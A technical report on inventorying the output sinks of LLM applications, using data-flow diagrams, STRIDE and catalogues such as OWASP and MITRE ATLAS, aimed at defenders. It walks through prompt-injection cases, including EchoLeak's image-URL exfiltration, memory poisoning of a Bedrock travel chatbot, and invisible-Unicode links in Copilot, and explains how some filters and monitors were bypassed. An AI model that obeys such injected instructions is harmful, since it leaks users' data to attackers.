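# Listing every output sink of an LLM application: threat modeling and data-flow analysis

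## Where the output of an LLM application takes effect

An LLM application is a program that includes a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text in response to text. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and the features that summarise mail in office software. Other programs display, store, forward or execute the text that the model generates, and the places where they do so are the application's output sinks. Security engineers want to find every sink because anyone who can influence what the model writes may also be able to influence what those programs do.

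### How the parts fit together

A program uses a model by sending it a prompt and receiving text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into standing instructions (the system prompt), context such as the conversation so far, and the current task. As Weber writes, "An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text."

Tools extend what a model's output can affect. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches a mailbox, that the developer has described in the prompt. To use it, the model writes the function's name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding program recognises the request, runs the function with its own credentials, and usually puts the result into the next prompt. Many developers call an application an agent when the model repeatedly decides which tool to use next, although usage of the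 term has not settled.

A tool call is text that a program interprets as a command, and programs interpret the rest of the output too. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a program calls a model. The program fills the gaps in a prompt template with values such as a user's query or a retrieved document. It then consumes the output, for example by passing it to a tool, or by storing or sending it without using a tool.

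Ordinary software can act on a model's output even when the model calls no tools. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (2025) describes an assistant for developers of PETSc, a library for scientific computing. Its model answers in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with plain characters. Other code converts the Markdown to HTML for a web page, extracts code blocks and can pass them to a compiler, and saves the questions and answers in a searchable database. The developers plan to feed material from that database back to the model.

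### A workplace assistant

A hypothetical company gives its employees an assistant with three tools, which search the employee's mail, search the web and send mail. Employees use it through a web page or a phone app, both of which render the Markdown in its replies, including links and images.

The company has also added a memory, which stores notes about each employee and adds them to the prompts of later sessions. Employees can export replies as files, and a notification service messages an employee's phone when a long task finishes. The application logs prompts and replies for the developers. Another team's ticketing system reads the assistant's summaries of customer complaints and opens tickets from them.

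This product is ordinary. Most people, if asked how it can affect the outside world, would name the tool that sends email, and a security review might well start there.

### Sources, sinks and consumers

A *source* is a place where data enters the application, such as an email, a web page or a user's message. The company controls some of its assistant's sources but not others; any stranger can email an employee, for example. This allows *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in data the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Models are vulnerable because, as Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos*, whatever an agent takes in enters the same context as the user's instructions, with no systematic separation between commands and untrusted content.

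Researchers at the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, according to Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024). Developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger's input changes a database command, but Rehberger found none for prompt injection. Models have since become harder to fool with crude instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also describes an injected email from 2025, written like a routine office message, that worked in 50% of tests. The company advises designing the system so that a successful injection can do only limited damage.

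According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a source and a sink, where a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A somewhat wider definition is more useful for an inventory. An *output sink* is a place where a person, program or service reads text that a model has influenced, and where that text can have an effect. A *consumer* is whatever reads the text, such as a browser, a database, a notification service, another model or a person.

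The same characters can be harmless to one consumer and a command to another. For example, a semicolon that is only punctuation in a chat window can end one command in a database query and let another begin. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives examples in which a system shell, a browser, a database, a file path and an email template each interpret a model's text differently. It recommends encoding the output for its destination, which a developer can do only after identifying that destination.

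In the week that OWASP's project on LLM applications began, GTKlondike had sketched an application as a data-flow diagram, a drawing of its parts and the flows between them, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*. He similarly argued that developers should trust the model's output no more than input from strangers. Outsiders can shape the output through the input, so developers need to guard the boundary between the model and the outside world in both directions.

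### What a check on tool calls leaves uncovered

*Mediation* is a check that every action must pass before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) offers a clear case: it intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and evaluates each one before the system carries it out, so that a refused operation never happens. A log that records the operation and raises an alarm afterwards is useful, but it does not mediate anything.

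Tool calls are a convenient place for such a check because the application already has to recognise and dispatch them. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each proposed call with a policy before the call runs. The core of the monitor has machine-checked proofs. The proofs hold only if the developer has declared every effect each tool can have, and the monitor can enforce only the rules that the developer includes in the policy.

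Even when actions involve tools, checks may miss some of them. *Metis* (2026) notes that the same effect can pass through different tools with different checks, and concludes that a gate must report which paths it mediates. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script and runs it. A monitor at the tool layer detects the declared action of running the script, but may not detect any of what the script then does.

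The larger gap concerns text that the model never submits as a tool call, because an ordinary answer can also cause a web request. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's mail and documents, in an attack they named EchoLeak. An outsider sent an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, the answer included a reference to an image whose web address contained confidential data. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the client fetched the image automatically, without a click from the employee, and that the request transmitted the data. Copilot had a filter that removed links from answers, but the filter missed a second Markdown link notation that the client also supported.

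A check on the assistant's "send" tools would have missed this request because the client made it. The case is well documented, but only as a demonstration by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

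A model's output can also become a stored instruction. In October 2025 the security research group Unit 42 built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, and switched on its memory. At the end of each session, the service uses a model to summarise the conversation, saves the summary, and inserts it into the instructions for later sessions. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes how hidden text on a web page led the model to write an attacker's instructions into that summary. The chatbot's reply to the user looked normal. In a later session the chatbot followed the stored instructions and sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

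The last step used the chatbot's web access tool, so a check on tool calls could have stopped it. Such a check could not have kept the instructions out of the memory, because the service itself routinely wrote the summary there. The researchers had left Amazon's optional guardrails off, and Amazon told them that switching on its prompt-attack policy gives effective protection. The demonstration shows that the attack can take this route, but it gives little evidence of how often it would succeed against a well-configured product.

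Other products implement memory differently. Rehberger found that ChatGPT saved memories by calling a memory tool, and that hidden instructions on a website could induce it to do so. A monitor on tool calls could have detected that write. The same monitor would miss a write in a product that saves memories without a tool call, even if the feature looks the same to users, so a designer has to look at the implementation.

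Database queries are harder to classify because they may or may not go through a tool call. OWASP gives the hypothetical case of a chat feature that turns requests into SQL, the language of database commands. If a user asks it to delete every table and nothing checks the query, the database runs it. If the developer has made the database a tool, a monitor can detect that the model is trying to run a query, but it must also analyze the query to determine whether it reads a row or deletes the table. If the program passes the model's answer directly to the database, there may be no tool call to monitor.

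It is difficult to judge how much of this happens outside laboratories. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list still includes improper output handling. The category fell from fifth place to tenth, which Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security-testing firm, calls the largest fall of any category. Expert votes determine most of the ranking, and incident data determines a quarter of it. The fall is some evidence that developers have learned to sanitise output, or that other problems have grown faster, but it is weak evidence about sinks in general because the categories overlap. For instance, vulnerability databases describe EchoLeak as information disclosure, and sensitive information disclosure is second on the same list.

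### Three kinds of harm

The harm at a sink depends on what the consumer does with the text. The consumer may send data out, as Copilot's client did when it requested the image. It may change or execute something, as when a database deletes a table, a shell runs a command, or the workplace assistant's ticketing system opens a ticket based on a false summary. The text may also enter a later prompt and change the application's behaviour from then on, as happened with the travel chatbot.

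Other authors use similar categories. Hempel and colleagues consider attackers who want to extract sensitive data, slip untrusted values into trusted arguments, change state without a trusted request, or leave something behind that affects later sessions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists leaks of private data, actions the user did not intend, and unintended changes in the model's behaviour. Rehberger uses the older triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which matches less closely. For example, he
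describes a false memory that makes ChatGPT refuse all further answers, which he classes as a loss of availability and this report classes as altered later behaviour.

The distinction matters in practice because a defence against one harm may do nothing about another. If the workplace assistant's clients never loaded images in replies, they would close the route that let EchoLeak work without a click. Blocking only unknown hosts would not be enough, because *EchoLeak* reports that the image request went through a Microsoft Teams domain that the content-loading rules allowed. Even blocking all images would not stop a plain English sentence, saved to the assistant's memory, that tells it to treat a certain supplier's invoices as approved, since the sentence contains no image or link. One harm can also lead to another. The travel chatbot first acquired a new instruction, which later caused it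 to leak the conversation history.

### How to know that the list is complete

A designer who knows every sink can put a suitable check at each. Approaches differ on how to tell whether the list of sinks is complete, and on how much depends on its completeness. Some designers look for sinks in system diagrams, catalogues of known cases or the code, and any sink they miss stays unguarded. Others label data and check the labels while the agent runs, which still requires a check at each place where data can leave. A third group blocks every channel that nobody has explicitly opened, so a forgotten sink does less damage if it lies behind the closed boundary.

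Claims of completeness often prove too broad when checked. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system built to check tool use in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Its author counted carefully and first claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but later withdrew the claim. Mediation was complete for two of the interfaces he had measured, but a third, through which ordinary programs call the kernel, had six unchecked paths.

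Hempel and colleagues try to make counting the sinks unnecessary. They run the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a few controlled exits, and examine whatever files and network requests cross its boundary, whether a tool call or a script produced them. Their guarantee assumes that the monitored channels are the only ways out. They also exclude harm from the text of the agent's response, which their monitor does not hold back. This exclusion may matter little for a coding agent whose owner reads its replies as plain text. But the workplace assistant's replies go to a browser and a phone app that render Markdown, and EchoLeak's data left through that kind of reply.

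## Finding sinks by drawing the data flows

Threat modeling means searching a system's design for ways an attacker could misuse it. Analysts usually begin with a data-flow diagram (DFD), which they can draw before anyone has written the code. The diagram can also include programs from different teams. For instance, the ticketing system that reads the workplace assistant's summaries may not appear anywhere in the assistant's own code.

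### Why do this before the code exists

A sink is easiest to remove while it is only an arrow on a drawing. Suppose the company's designers notice that the ticketing system will act on summaries of complaints that strangers write. They could require a person to approve each ticket, or send the ticketing system a category from a fixed list instead of free text. Either change is harder to make once the automatic tickets are in use, because it takes away something support staff rely on.

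Companies have been moving security work earlier for this reason. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in a report for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, describe a shift from building every feature and then testing for vulnerabilities to considering security while engineers are still settling requirements and architecture. *Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026) describes the usual process, in which experts list the threats to each planned flow and then choose security features to counter them.

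There is a little evidence that threat modeling improves the security requirements people write. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes teams of master's students who wrote security requirements for a newspaper's publishing system before and after they modeled its threats. Beforehand, every team assumed that some kind of login existed and neglected authentication, although the instructors had explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, protected channels for credentials, and sessions that expire. Only four teams took part, and some of the improvement may have come from a second look at a familiar system, so the researchers present it as a preliminary observation.

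### Elements, boundaries and threat classes

A DFD contains four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system outside the designers' control, such as an employee or a search engine. A process is code that does something with data, a data store keeps data, and a data flow is an arrow showing where data moves. Analysts also draw trust boundaries, which are lines marking where data passes between parts they trust to different degrees. On the workplace assistant's diagram, one boundary would separate the strangers who send email from the company's mail server.

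Data-flow diagrams come in levels of detail. Level 0, the context diagram, typically shows the whole application as a single process surrounded by its users and outside services. Level 1 splits the application into its main processes and data stores, and analysts can keep splitting if the system is complicated.

STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six classes of threat, is the most common way to analyse a DFD. Analysts go through the diagram element by element and consider only the classes that apply to each element's type. Scandariato and colleagues taught their students the following version.

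| Threat class | What the attacker achieves | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates a legitimate user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Alters data or other resources | Flows, stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Can deny having done something | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | Flows, stores, processes |
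| Denial of service | Makes a resource unavailable | Flows, stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access reserved for others | Processes |

For each combination, the method supplies a checklist of specific threats, and the analysts discard those that their stated assumptions rule out. For example, if they assume the connections are unencrypted, they can ignore attacks on the encryption.

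This works less well for sinks. For the flow that carries a reply from the workplace assistant to an employee's browser, an analyst using the table would consider whether someone could alter, read or block the reply in transit. Encryption deals with most of the first two threats. But EchoLeak needed no tampering in transit, because the model wrote the dangerous image reference. An analyst could still find the problem by treating the browser as a process and considering how it might disclose information, but that takes some knowledge of what browsers do with images in Markdown.

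Trust boundaries can also cause analysts to miss sinks. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), explain that analysts generally trust the components inside a boundary and concentrate on flows that cross it. This saves a lot of work, but in the workplace assistant, the database of complaint summaries and the ticketing system may both be inside the company's boundary, even though a stranger's email influenced the text that passes between them. Nagaraja and Bahsi place one of their eight boundaries around the model and treat everything that crosses it, in either direction, as untrusted. An analyst who does the same must still remember that the text came from a model when it appears two or three arrows later in the diagram.

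The symbol chosen for the model also affects which threats the analyst checks. Nagaraja and Bahsi run a model on their own infrastructure and draw it as a process, so all six threat classes apply. If they had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, which is checked mainly for spoofing and repudiation. The diagram would still show text flowing out of the model, but the analyst would have fewer cues to consider what that text might do.

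### Following the text to its last reader

A search for sinks needs a different routine, one that follows the model's text instead of inspecting each element separately:

1. Mark every process that calls a model.
2. Follow every arrow out of that process, and note what reads the text at the other end and what triggers the reading.
3. If the reader stores, forwards or rewrites the text, continue along each of its own outgoing arrows. A store is never the end of a branch, because somebody built it so that something could read from it.
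4. Stop only where nothing further reads the text, or where the branch joins a path already traced.
5. For each reader, record what harm the text could do there and which check, if any, already stands in the way.

In graph theory terms, the first four steps find every node reachable from a model. They always finish, even if the application feeds its output back into its prompts, because the diagram has a finite number of nodes.

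Two processes in the workplace assistant call a model. One answers employees, chooses tools and summarises complaints, and the other writes the memory notes at the end of each session. Tracing their output produces the inventory below. The assistant and the checks in the last column are invented, but the checks are typical of what a team might have in place before looking for sinks.

| Flow | Consumer | Trigger | Possible harm | Existing check |
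|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to web page | Browser, which also requests any images | Reply appears | Data leaves in an image's address | Page loads images only from approved hosts |
| Reply to phone app | App's Markdown renderer | Reply appears | Data leaves in an image's address | None |
| Reply kept in conversation | The model | Employee's next message | Injected instruction stays in force | None |
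| Web search query | Outside search engine | Tool call | Data leaves in the query | None; the team regards searching as harmless |
| Mail search query | Mail server | Tool call | Confidential or hostile mail enters the prompt | Employee's own access rights |
| Outgoing mail | Recipients, their mail programs and their AI assistants | Tool call | Data leaves; a recipient acts on a false message | Employee confirms each message |
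| Memory note | The model | Next session starts | Assistant's behaviour changes | None |
| Exported file | Spreadsheet or word processor | Employee opens the file | Program runs a formula or loads outside content | Program's own warning |
| Notification | Push service and lock screen | Long task finishes | Outsiders see confidential text | Length limit |
| Log entry | Log viewer in a developer's browser | Developer opens the log | Browser runs a script with the developer's access | Only developers can log in |
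| Complaint summary | Ticketing system | New summary arrives | False ticket starts a refund | Form requires certain fields |
| Ticket update | Customer's mail program | Ticket changes | Data leaves in the update | None |

Only three of the twelve rows begin with a tool call. The two rows for replies have different checks because the web team restricted where the page can load images from, and that rule doesn't affect the phone app. The check on the log limits who can open it, but not what its contents can do once a developer opens it.

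The last row is the easiest to miss. The ticketing system emails customers when their tickets change, and those emails quote the summary, so text from the model reaches people outside the company without the assistant using its mail tool. To notice this sink, somebody has to put two facts on the same drawing: the assistant writes summaries to a database, which its developers know, and the ticketing system emails the contents of a text field, which the ticketing developers know.

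Treating several elements of the same type as one, which STRIDE permits to avoid repetition, is unsafe when listing sinks. A team that has noted eavesdropping on one data flow need not repeat it for the others, but sinks of the same type can carry different risks. For example, a browser and a spreadsheet program both receive text along an ordinary arrow in the diagram, but only the spreadsheet program might run a formula in it.

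The published studies discussed below tested STRIDE and related methods, not this exact routine, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

### An early diagram and two automated proposals

The AI Village diagram, which GTKlondike drew with input from other members of that security community, is an early attempt at a general DFD for LLM applications. It has four elements: the outside sources of prompts, the model, the functions that run on the server, and private data. A trust boundary separates the model from each of the other three. GTKlondike worked through the STRIDE classes at each boundary and listed seven weaknesses. These include a function that executes the model's output without filtering it and a function whose output returns to the model.

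GTKlondike treats the boundary with the outside world as two-way, so his analysis includes a reply that runs a script in the user's browser. But most of the rows in the workplace assistant's inventory would disappear at this level of detail. The browser, the phone app and the notification service would all merge into the user. He assumes that the application stores conversations for debugging, but he discusses this as a privacy matter and does not trace what reads them. He offers the diagram as a starting point and warns that the list is not exhaustive.

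Drawing and analysing a diagram takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the work with LLMs. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that would collect design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data, retrieve the relevant parts, and have an LLM write the threat model. The tool would then check the result and score its quality. Because diagrams go out of date, it would also regenerate the threat model when a developer adds a component.

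So far the proposal is mostly a plan. The researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of one simple application and asked for a threat model, without building the retrieval system or supplying examples. ChatGPT referred to suitable lists of threats and asked whether to analyse the whole system or a single component. The researchers do not report how many threats ChatGPT found or how many were real. They note that there is no agreed benchmark for threat models, and they intend to develop one.

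*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that reads the diagram as an image. Three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, each list the threats they detect, and a separate reasoning model combines the lists. The paper also adds a seventh class to STRIDE, reflected in the prototype's name, for attacks on AI agents, including prompt injection, corrupted context and unsafe use of tools.

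The researchers trained ASTRIDE's vision models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams and set aside a sixth for testing, but the evaluation gives no precision or recall on the test diagrams. It consists of training curves, which the researchers say show signs of overfitting, and a few examples of output before and after training. In one example, a model that identified only prompt injection before training also identified corrupted context and unsafe tool use afterward. This is encouraging, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". The examples also focus on tools and memory. The paper does not test whether the system would notice that a browser fetches images, and because the system starts from a finished diagram, it depends on somebody having drawn that flow.

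### Three methods on one company's system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, Hamburg, July 2026) comes closest to testing whether threat modeling finds output sinks. It applies three methods designed for AI to a system that a small or medium-sized company built. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and generates market reports tailored to each customer. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

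The researchers took the methods from the eight papers that met their criteria, out of 337 search results. The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn organises the analysis around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts to the diagram, takes threats from outside databases, and includes software that automates part of the work.

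The researchers counted three LLM-assisted processes in the company's system, but they analyzed four that they describe as aided by generative AI, along with the flows directly into and out of them. They then compared the threats they found with each method against OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications.

None of the three methods identified any threats under "Improper Output Handling", the OWASP category for programs that use a model's text without adequate checks. They were much better at finding threats in what enters the model. All three identified data or model poisoning, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI identified prompt injection in all four processes. All three also found ways to leak sensitive information and to exhaust the system's resources. None identified supply-chain vulnerabilities, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, or misinformation.

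The diagram did include this sink. It shows customer reports leaving the process that generates them, and both ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI flagged that flow as a possible leak of sensitive information. But the analysis did not record the threat that the text could do something harmful in whatever program opened it.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven qualities, including the effort required and the ability to identify AI-specific threats. The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks the most valuable threats to know about. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The developers wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticket system before adopting any of the methods.

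The most serious limitation is that the study covered one system at one company. The same methods might have found different threats in a coding agent or a chatbot that renders Markdown. The researchers also had to match each threat to an OWASP category, and they chose to leave a category blank when the match was unclear, so a more generous reading might have filled some gaps. The developers had not used the methods themselves. No one established that the customer reports contained an exploitable flaw, so the empty row is evidence about what the methods look for, not evidence that they missed a vulnerability.

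Their analysis was also too narrow for a sink inventory because it did not follow text through later processes to sinks such as the system's dashboards. For future work, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose something closer to the tracing routine, with methods that model where flawed output spreads through a system and who is responsible for checking it.

### How much analysts overlook

Researchers had found large gaps in threat models long before applications included LLMs. Scandariato and colleagues taught STRIDE to 57 students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed the publishing system, and two experts compared each team's results with the threats that applied. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid (precision), but the team found only 36% of the threats that applied (recall).

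On average, a team reported 21 valid threats and overlooked 39. The experts looked for threats that the students kept forgetting but found none. They suspected that the length of the checklists had overwhelmed the students. Most students had rated the method as easy or moderately difficult, and did not seem to realise how many threats they had missed.

Professionals might do better than students, though these students had received more training than was standard at Microsoft. The figure of 0.36 may also overstate how well the method works, because the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in STRIDE's checklists. A team could score perfectly and still miss any threat the checklists omit, and such omissions were the problem with output handling in Hamburg.

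Data flow diagrams (DFDs) may contribute less than their place in the method suggests. As recently as 2024, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wrote in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* that nobody had studied how DFDs affect analysts' performance. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to tell the real threats in a list from the fabricated ones. Some students had a DFD along with a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The DFD made no significant difference to their accuracy, although the students considered it more useful.

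This experiment tested whether people could judge if a listed threat was real, which comes later than the search for sinks and is a different task from thinking of threats. A sequence diagram also already shows many of the same exchanges between components as a data-flow diagram. Still, the result suggests caution about the common argument that diagrams are worth using because their users find them helpful.

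### Would a more detailed diagram help?

People who favour threat modeling can reply that the failures above come from coarse diagrams, and that the remedy is to draw them in more detail. Analysts who draw a single arrow from the assistant to the user, for example, are likely to miss the phone's lock screen.

The student teams offer a rough test. The experts judged all the diagrams in the first two years to be correct, so drawing errors do not explain the missed threats. The diagrams had 7 to 26 elements, and their size did not correlate with the number of valid threats the teams found. The team with the smallest diagram found 53 valid threats and overlooked 2, while the team with the largest found 15 and overlooked 45.

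In the third year, four new teams drew larger diagrams, averaging 47 elements compared with 14 before. They took almost three times as long, and their recall was slightly lower, at 0.31. The comparison is weaker than it appears because the third-year system was more complicated, with login and access controls added, and only one expert marked the results. Still, it doesn't support the idea that larger diagrams lead to more complete results.

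Adding technical labels to the diagram looks more promising. Scandariato and colleagues describe an alternative to STRIDE by Dhillon, who labels each part with details such as a component's programming language or whether a flow carries web traffic or database commands. Analysts then compare the diagram with a library of 35 patterns. For instance, wherever a process provides a web interface, they must consider cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser. Dhillon reported from 30 industrial projects that this method found threats as effectively as STRIDE and in less time, but he gave only anecdotal evidence.

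In a sink inventory, the corresponding label would describe how the consumer interprets the text: as Markdown, a database command, a spreadsheet formula, or part of a prompt. The label "Reply to browser" gives an analyst very little information, but adding "which renders Markdown and fetches images" comes close to describing EchoLeak.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare study supports the same point. They started with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added OWASP's category for output handling by hand because ATLAS had no equivalent. When they applied STRIDE to their model, they identified an attack in which a script in the LLM's output runs in a patient portal and gives the attacker access to health data.

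Their diagram used no more advanced notation than the one in Hamburg and was about the same size, with 49 elements to Hamburg's 46. The difference was the list of threats the researchers applied to it. The two systems are too dissimilar for a proper comparison, and finding a threat just after adding it to the list is not a demanding test. The published analysis also covers only one element of each type, so it does not show whether the researchers would have traced the model's text into the system's log store and on to whoever reads the logs.

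No method can analyse a flow that is missing from the drawing. Someone who does not know that chat clients fetch images automatically will consider the branch finished when the reply reaches the screen. Asking them for more detail gives them no reason to draw an arrow from the client to an outside server.

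## Finding sinks from a catalogue of known ones

A list of past failures can supply a fact that an analyst lacks. By 2024 Rehberger had reported at least eleven products that could leak data by displaying an image, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. Their makers employ many security engineers, so the repetition suggests that the teams didn't know that showing an answer on a screen can send a request to a stranger's server. Anyone who has read the list can check a new product for the same flaw.

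Someone working from a catalogue starts with known consumers and checks whether the product has each one. This suits a team that has inherited an application without a diagram. The catalogue also covers how other companies' software behaves, which a team's own design documents rarely do. For instance, the developers of the workplace assistant may never have considered what Slack does with a web address an employee pastes into it.

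### OWASP's entry on output handling

OWASP's "Improper Output Handling" is the closest thing to a standard list of sinks. According to OWASP, failing to check a model's text can lead to scripts running in a user's browser, forged requests, and attackers' code running on a server.

The 2025 entry has less about data exfiltration. Where it mentions Markdown, the danger is a script running in the browser. In one scenario, a website summariser sends a user's data to an attacker's server, but the entry does not identify which component makes the request. The only mention of images that load automatically is in the title of an article in the reference list. The entry does not mention memory, notifications or link previews.

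OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026, in which the entry fell to tenth place but became broader. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now explicitly includes terminals and code editors that interpret control characters, as well as clients that automatically fetch outside resources. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that it also covers insecure code written by coding assistants.

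Even the wider version leaves much of an inventory to other entries. Respan explains that output that is wrong, rather than unsafe to use, comes under "Misinformation". Instructions that persist in memory come under "Prompt Injection", secrets in logs and tool arguments under "Sensitive Information Disclosure", and tools with too many permissions under "Excessive Agency". OWASP also has a separate top ten for agents.

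These divisions make sense for ranking risks, but they spread the sinks across several entries. For example, a stranger's email might lead the workplace assistant to write a false complaint summary, which causes the ticketing system to start a refund. The best place to prevent the refund is the ticketing system, but a designer who read only the entry on output handling might not look there, because the case looks like misinformation.

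### MITRE's technique AML.T0077

MITRE ATLAS has a narrower entry, *LLM Response Rendering*, which describes an attacker who gets a model to include private information in its reply, in a form that the user's client hides when it displays the reply. The client then sends the information out. In the main example, as in EchoLeak, the client does this by loading an image without a click from the user. Variants use HTML tags or Markdown.

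This describes one sink exactly, but it doesn't cover replies that run scripts, change a database or enter the assistant's memory. MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* describes a related technique, in which an attacker makes a reply look trustworthy by manipulating its links, citations or suggested next steps.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines its tactics by the attacker's goal, such as persistence or exfiltration. Grouping by goal helps an investigator reconstruct an attack, and Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) uses MITRE's techniques to classify incidents and research cases. It is less convenient for a designer who wants to know everything a browser might do with a reply, because those actions are spread across several techniques.

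The entry is also little help in choosing a control. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition but does not yet define any of the artifacts that would link the technique to countermeasures.

### An early survey

Rehberger's *Trust No AI* collects exploits he had already published, mostly in 2023 and 2024. It covers far more kinds of sink than AML.T0077 does, including previews, links, terminals and memory, and it often records the fix. Vendors have since fixed many of the flaws, and the paper can't show how common each one was because Rehberger chose which products to examine.

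The survey is arranged by confidentiality, integrity and availability, which separates cases that belong together. Links appear under confidentiality because a link's address can carry data to an attacker, and again under integrity because Gemini, Google's assistant, could show a link that put the user in a Google Meet call with a scammer. The same software displays both kinds of link, but a rule that allows only Google addresses would stop many of the first kind and let the second through. A designer should consider both when writing the rule.

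### The catalogue

The table below is arranged by consumer. Its second column counts only what a person must do after the text reaches the sink, and excludes any action needed to start the attack. For example, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the click is the victim opening the attacker's link at the start.

| Consumer | Action needed at the sink | When the effect occurs | What can leave or change | Main control |
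|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown or HTML renderer, for images | None | Reply appears | Data leaves in the image's address | Load no outside images, or only from approved hosts |
| The same renderer, for links | Click | User follows the link | Data leaves in the address; user reaches a scam | Show links as plain text, or limit destinations |
| Diagram renderer | None or a click, depending on the tool | Diagram appears or user clicks on it | As for images and links | Disable links and outside content in diagrams |
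| Phone, desktop and editor clients | As above | Reply appears | As above | Clean the reply on the server |
| Terminal | None | A program prints the text | Clipboard contents; what the user sees | Encode control characters |
| Push service and lock screen | None | Notification arrives | Bystanders see confidential text | Use fixed wording |
| Link previewer in chat software | None | Someone posts the link | Data leaves in the address | Turn off previews; remove links |
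| Web page fetcher | None | During the task | Data leaves in the requested address | Limit destinations |
| Memory | None | Later sessions | The assistant's behaviour | Require approval; keep each note's origin |
| Document or PDF program | Exporting or opening the file | File is created or opened | Data leaves when the program fetches content | Export without outside content |
| Package manager, or program reading settings | Running the program | Next installation or start | Outside code runs; permissions change | Review changes; allow only approved packages |
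| Log viewer, dashboard or approval prompt | Opening it | Someone reviews the record | What the reviewer sees and approves | Encode text for that display |
| Database | None | Query runs | Records leak, change or disappear | Limit the account's rights |
| Shell | None | Command runs | Files change; data leaves over the network | Isolate it and restrict its network |
| Browser, for scripts | None | Page appears | Attacker takes over the user's account | Encode output; set a content security policy |
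| Another agent | None | Agent reads the message | Anything that agent's tools can do | Send fixed fields; limit its tools |

ATLAS marks techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and a team could usefully add the same grades to its own copy of this catalogue. Most of the cases below are researchers' demonstrations, and a few entries are supported only by a plausible mechanism.

### Renderers

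A renderer turns notation into what the user sees. EchoLeak is the best-known recent leak through images. Its request went through a host that Microsoft's rules allowed, so an approved host should serve only a fixed set of images and not fetch other addresses on request. Sending all images through the company's own proxy doesn't help if the proxy will request any address, because the proxy then sends the data to the attacker.

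A link sends data only when the user clicks it, but this gives limited protection because users can't always see what data a link contains. In February 2024, Rehberger found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit with a phishing email. Instructions in the email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, written in invisible Unicode characters. The link looked ordinary, and clicking it sent the hidden data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

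A person can't judge a link by looking at it if part of the address is invisible. Amazon stopped rendering links in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, to deal with a similar problem. A less drastic option is to remove invisible characters and show the full address before the link opens, but long addresses are hard to read, and many people will click anyway.

Diagram tools need a separate check. They turn a text description into a picture, and some allow links or outside images in it. If a different library draws the diagrams, the team's rule for Markdown images may not apply to them.

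### Clients that treat the same text differently

A fix in one client can leave the others exposed. OpenAI added a check called *url_safe* to stop ChatGPT from leaking data through images. In December 2023 Rehberger found that the phone apps lacked it. In 2024 OpenAI released a macOS desktop app that also lacked it. The phone and web rows in the workplace assistant's inventory differ in the same way.

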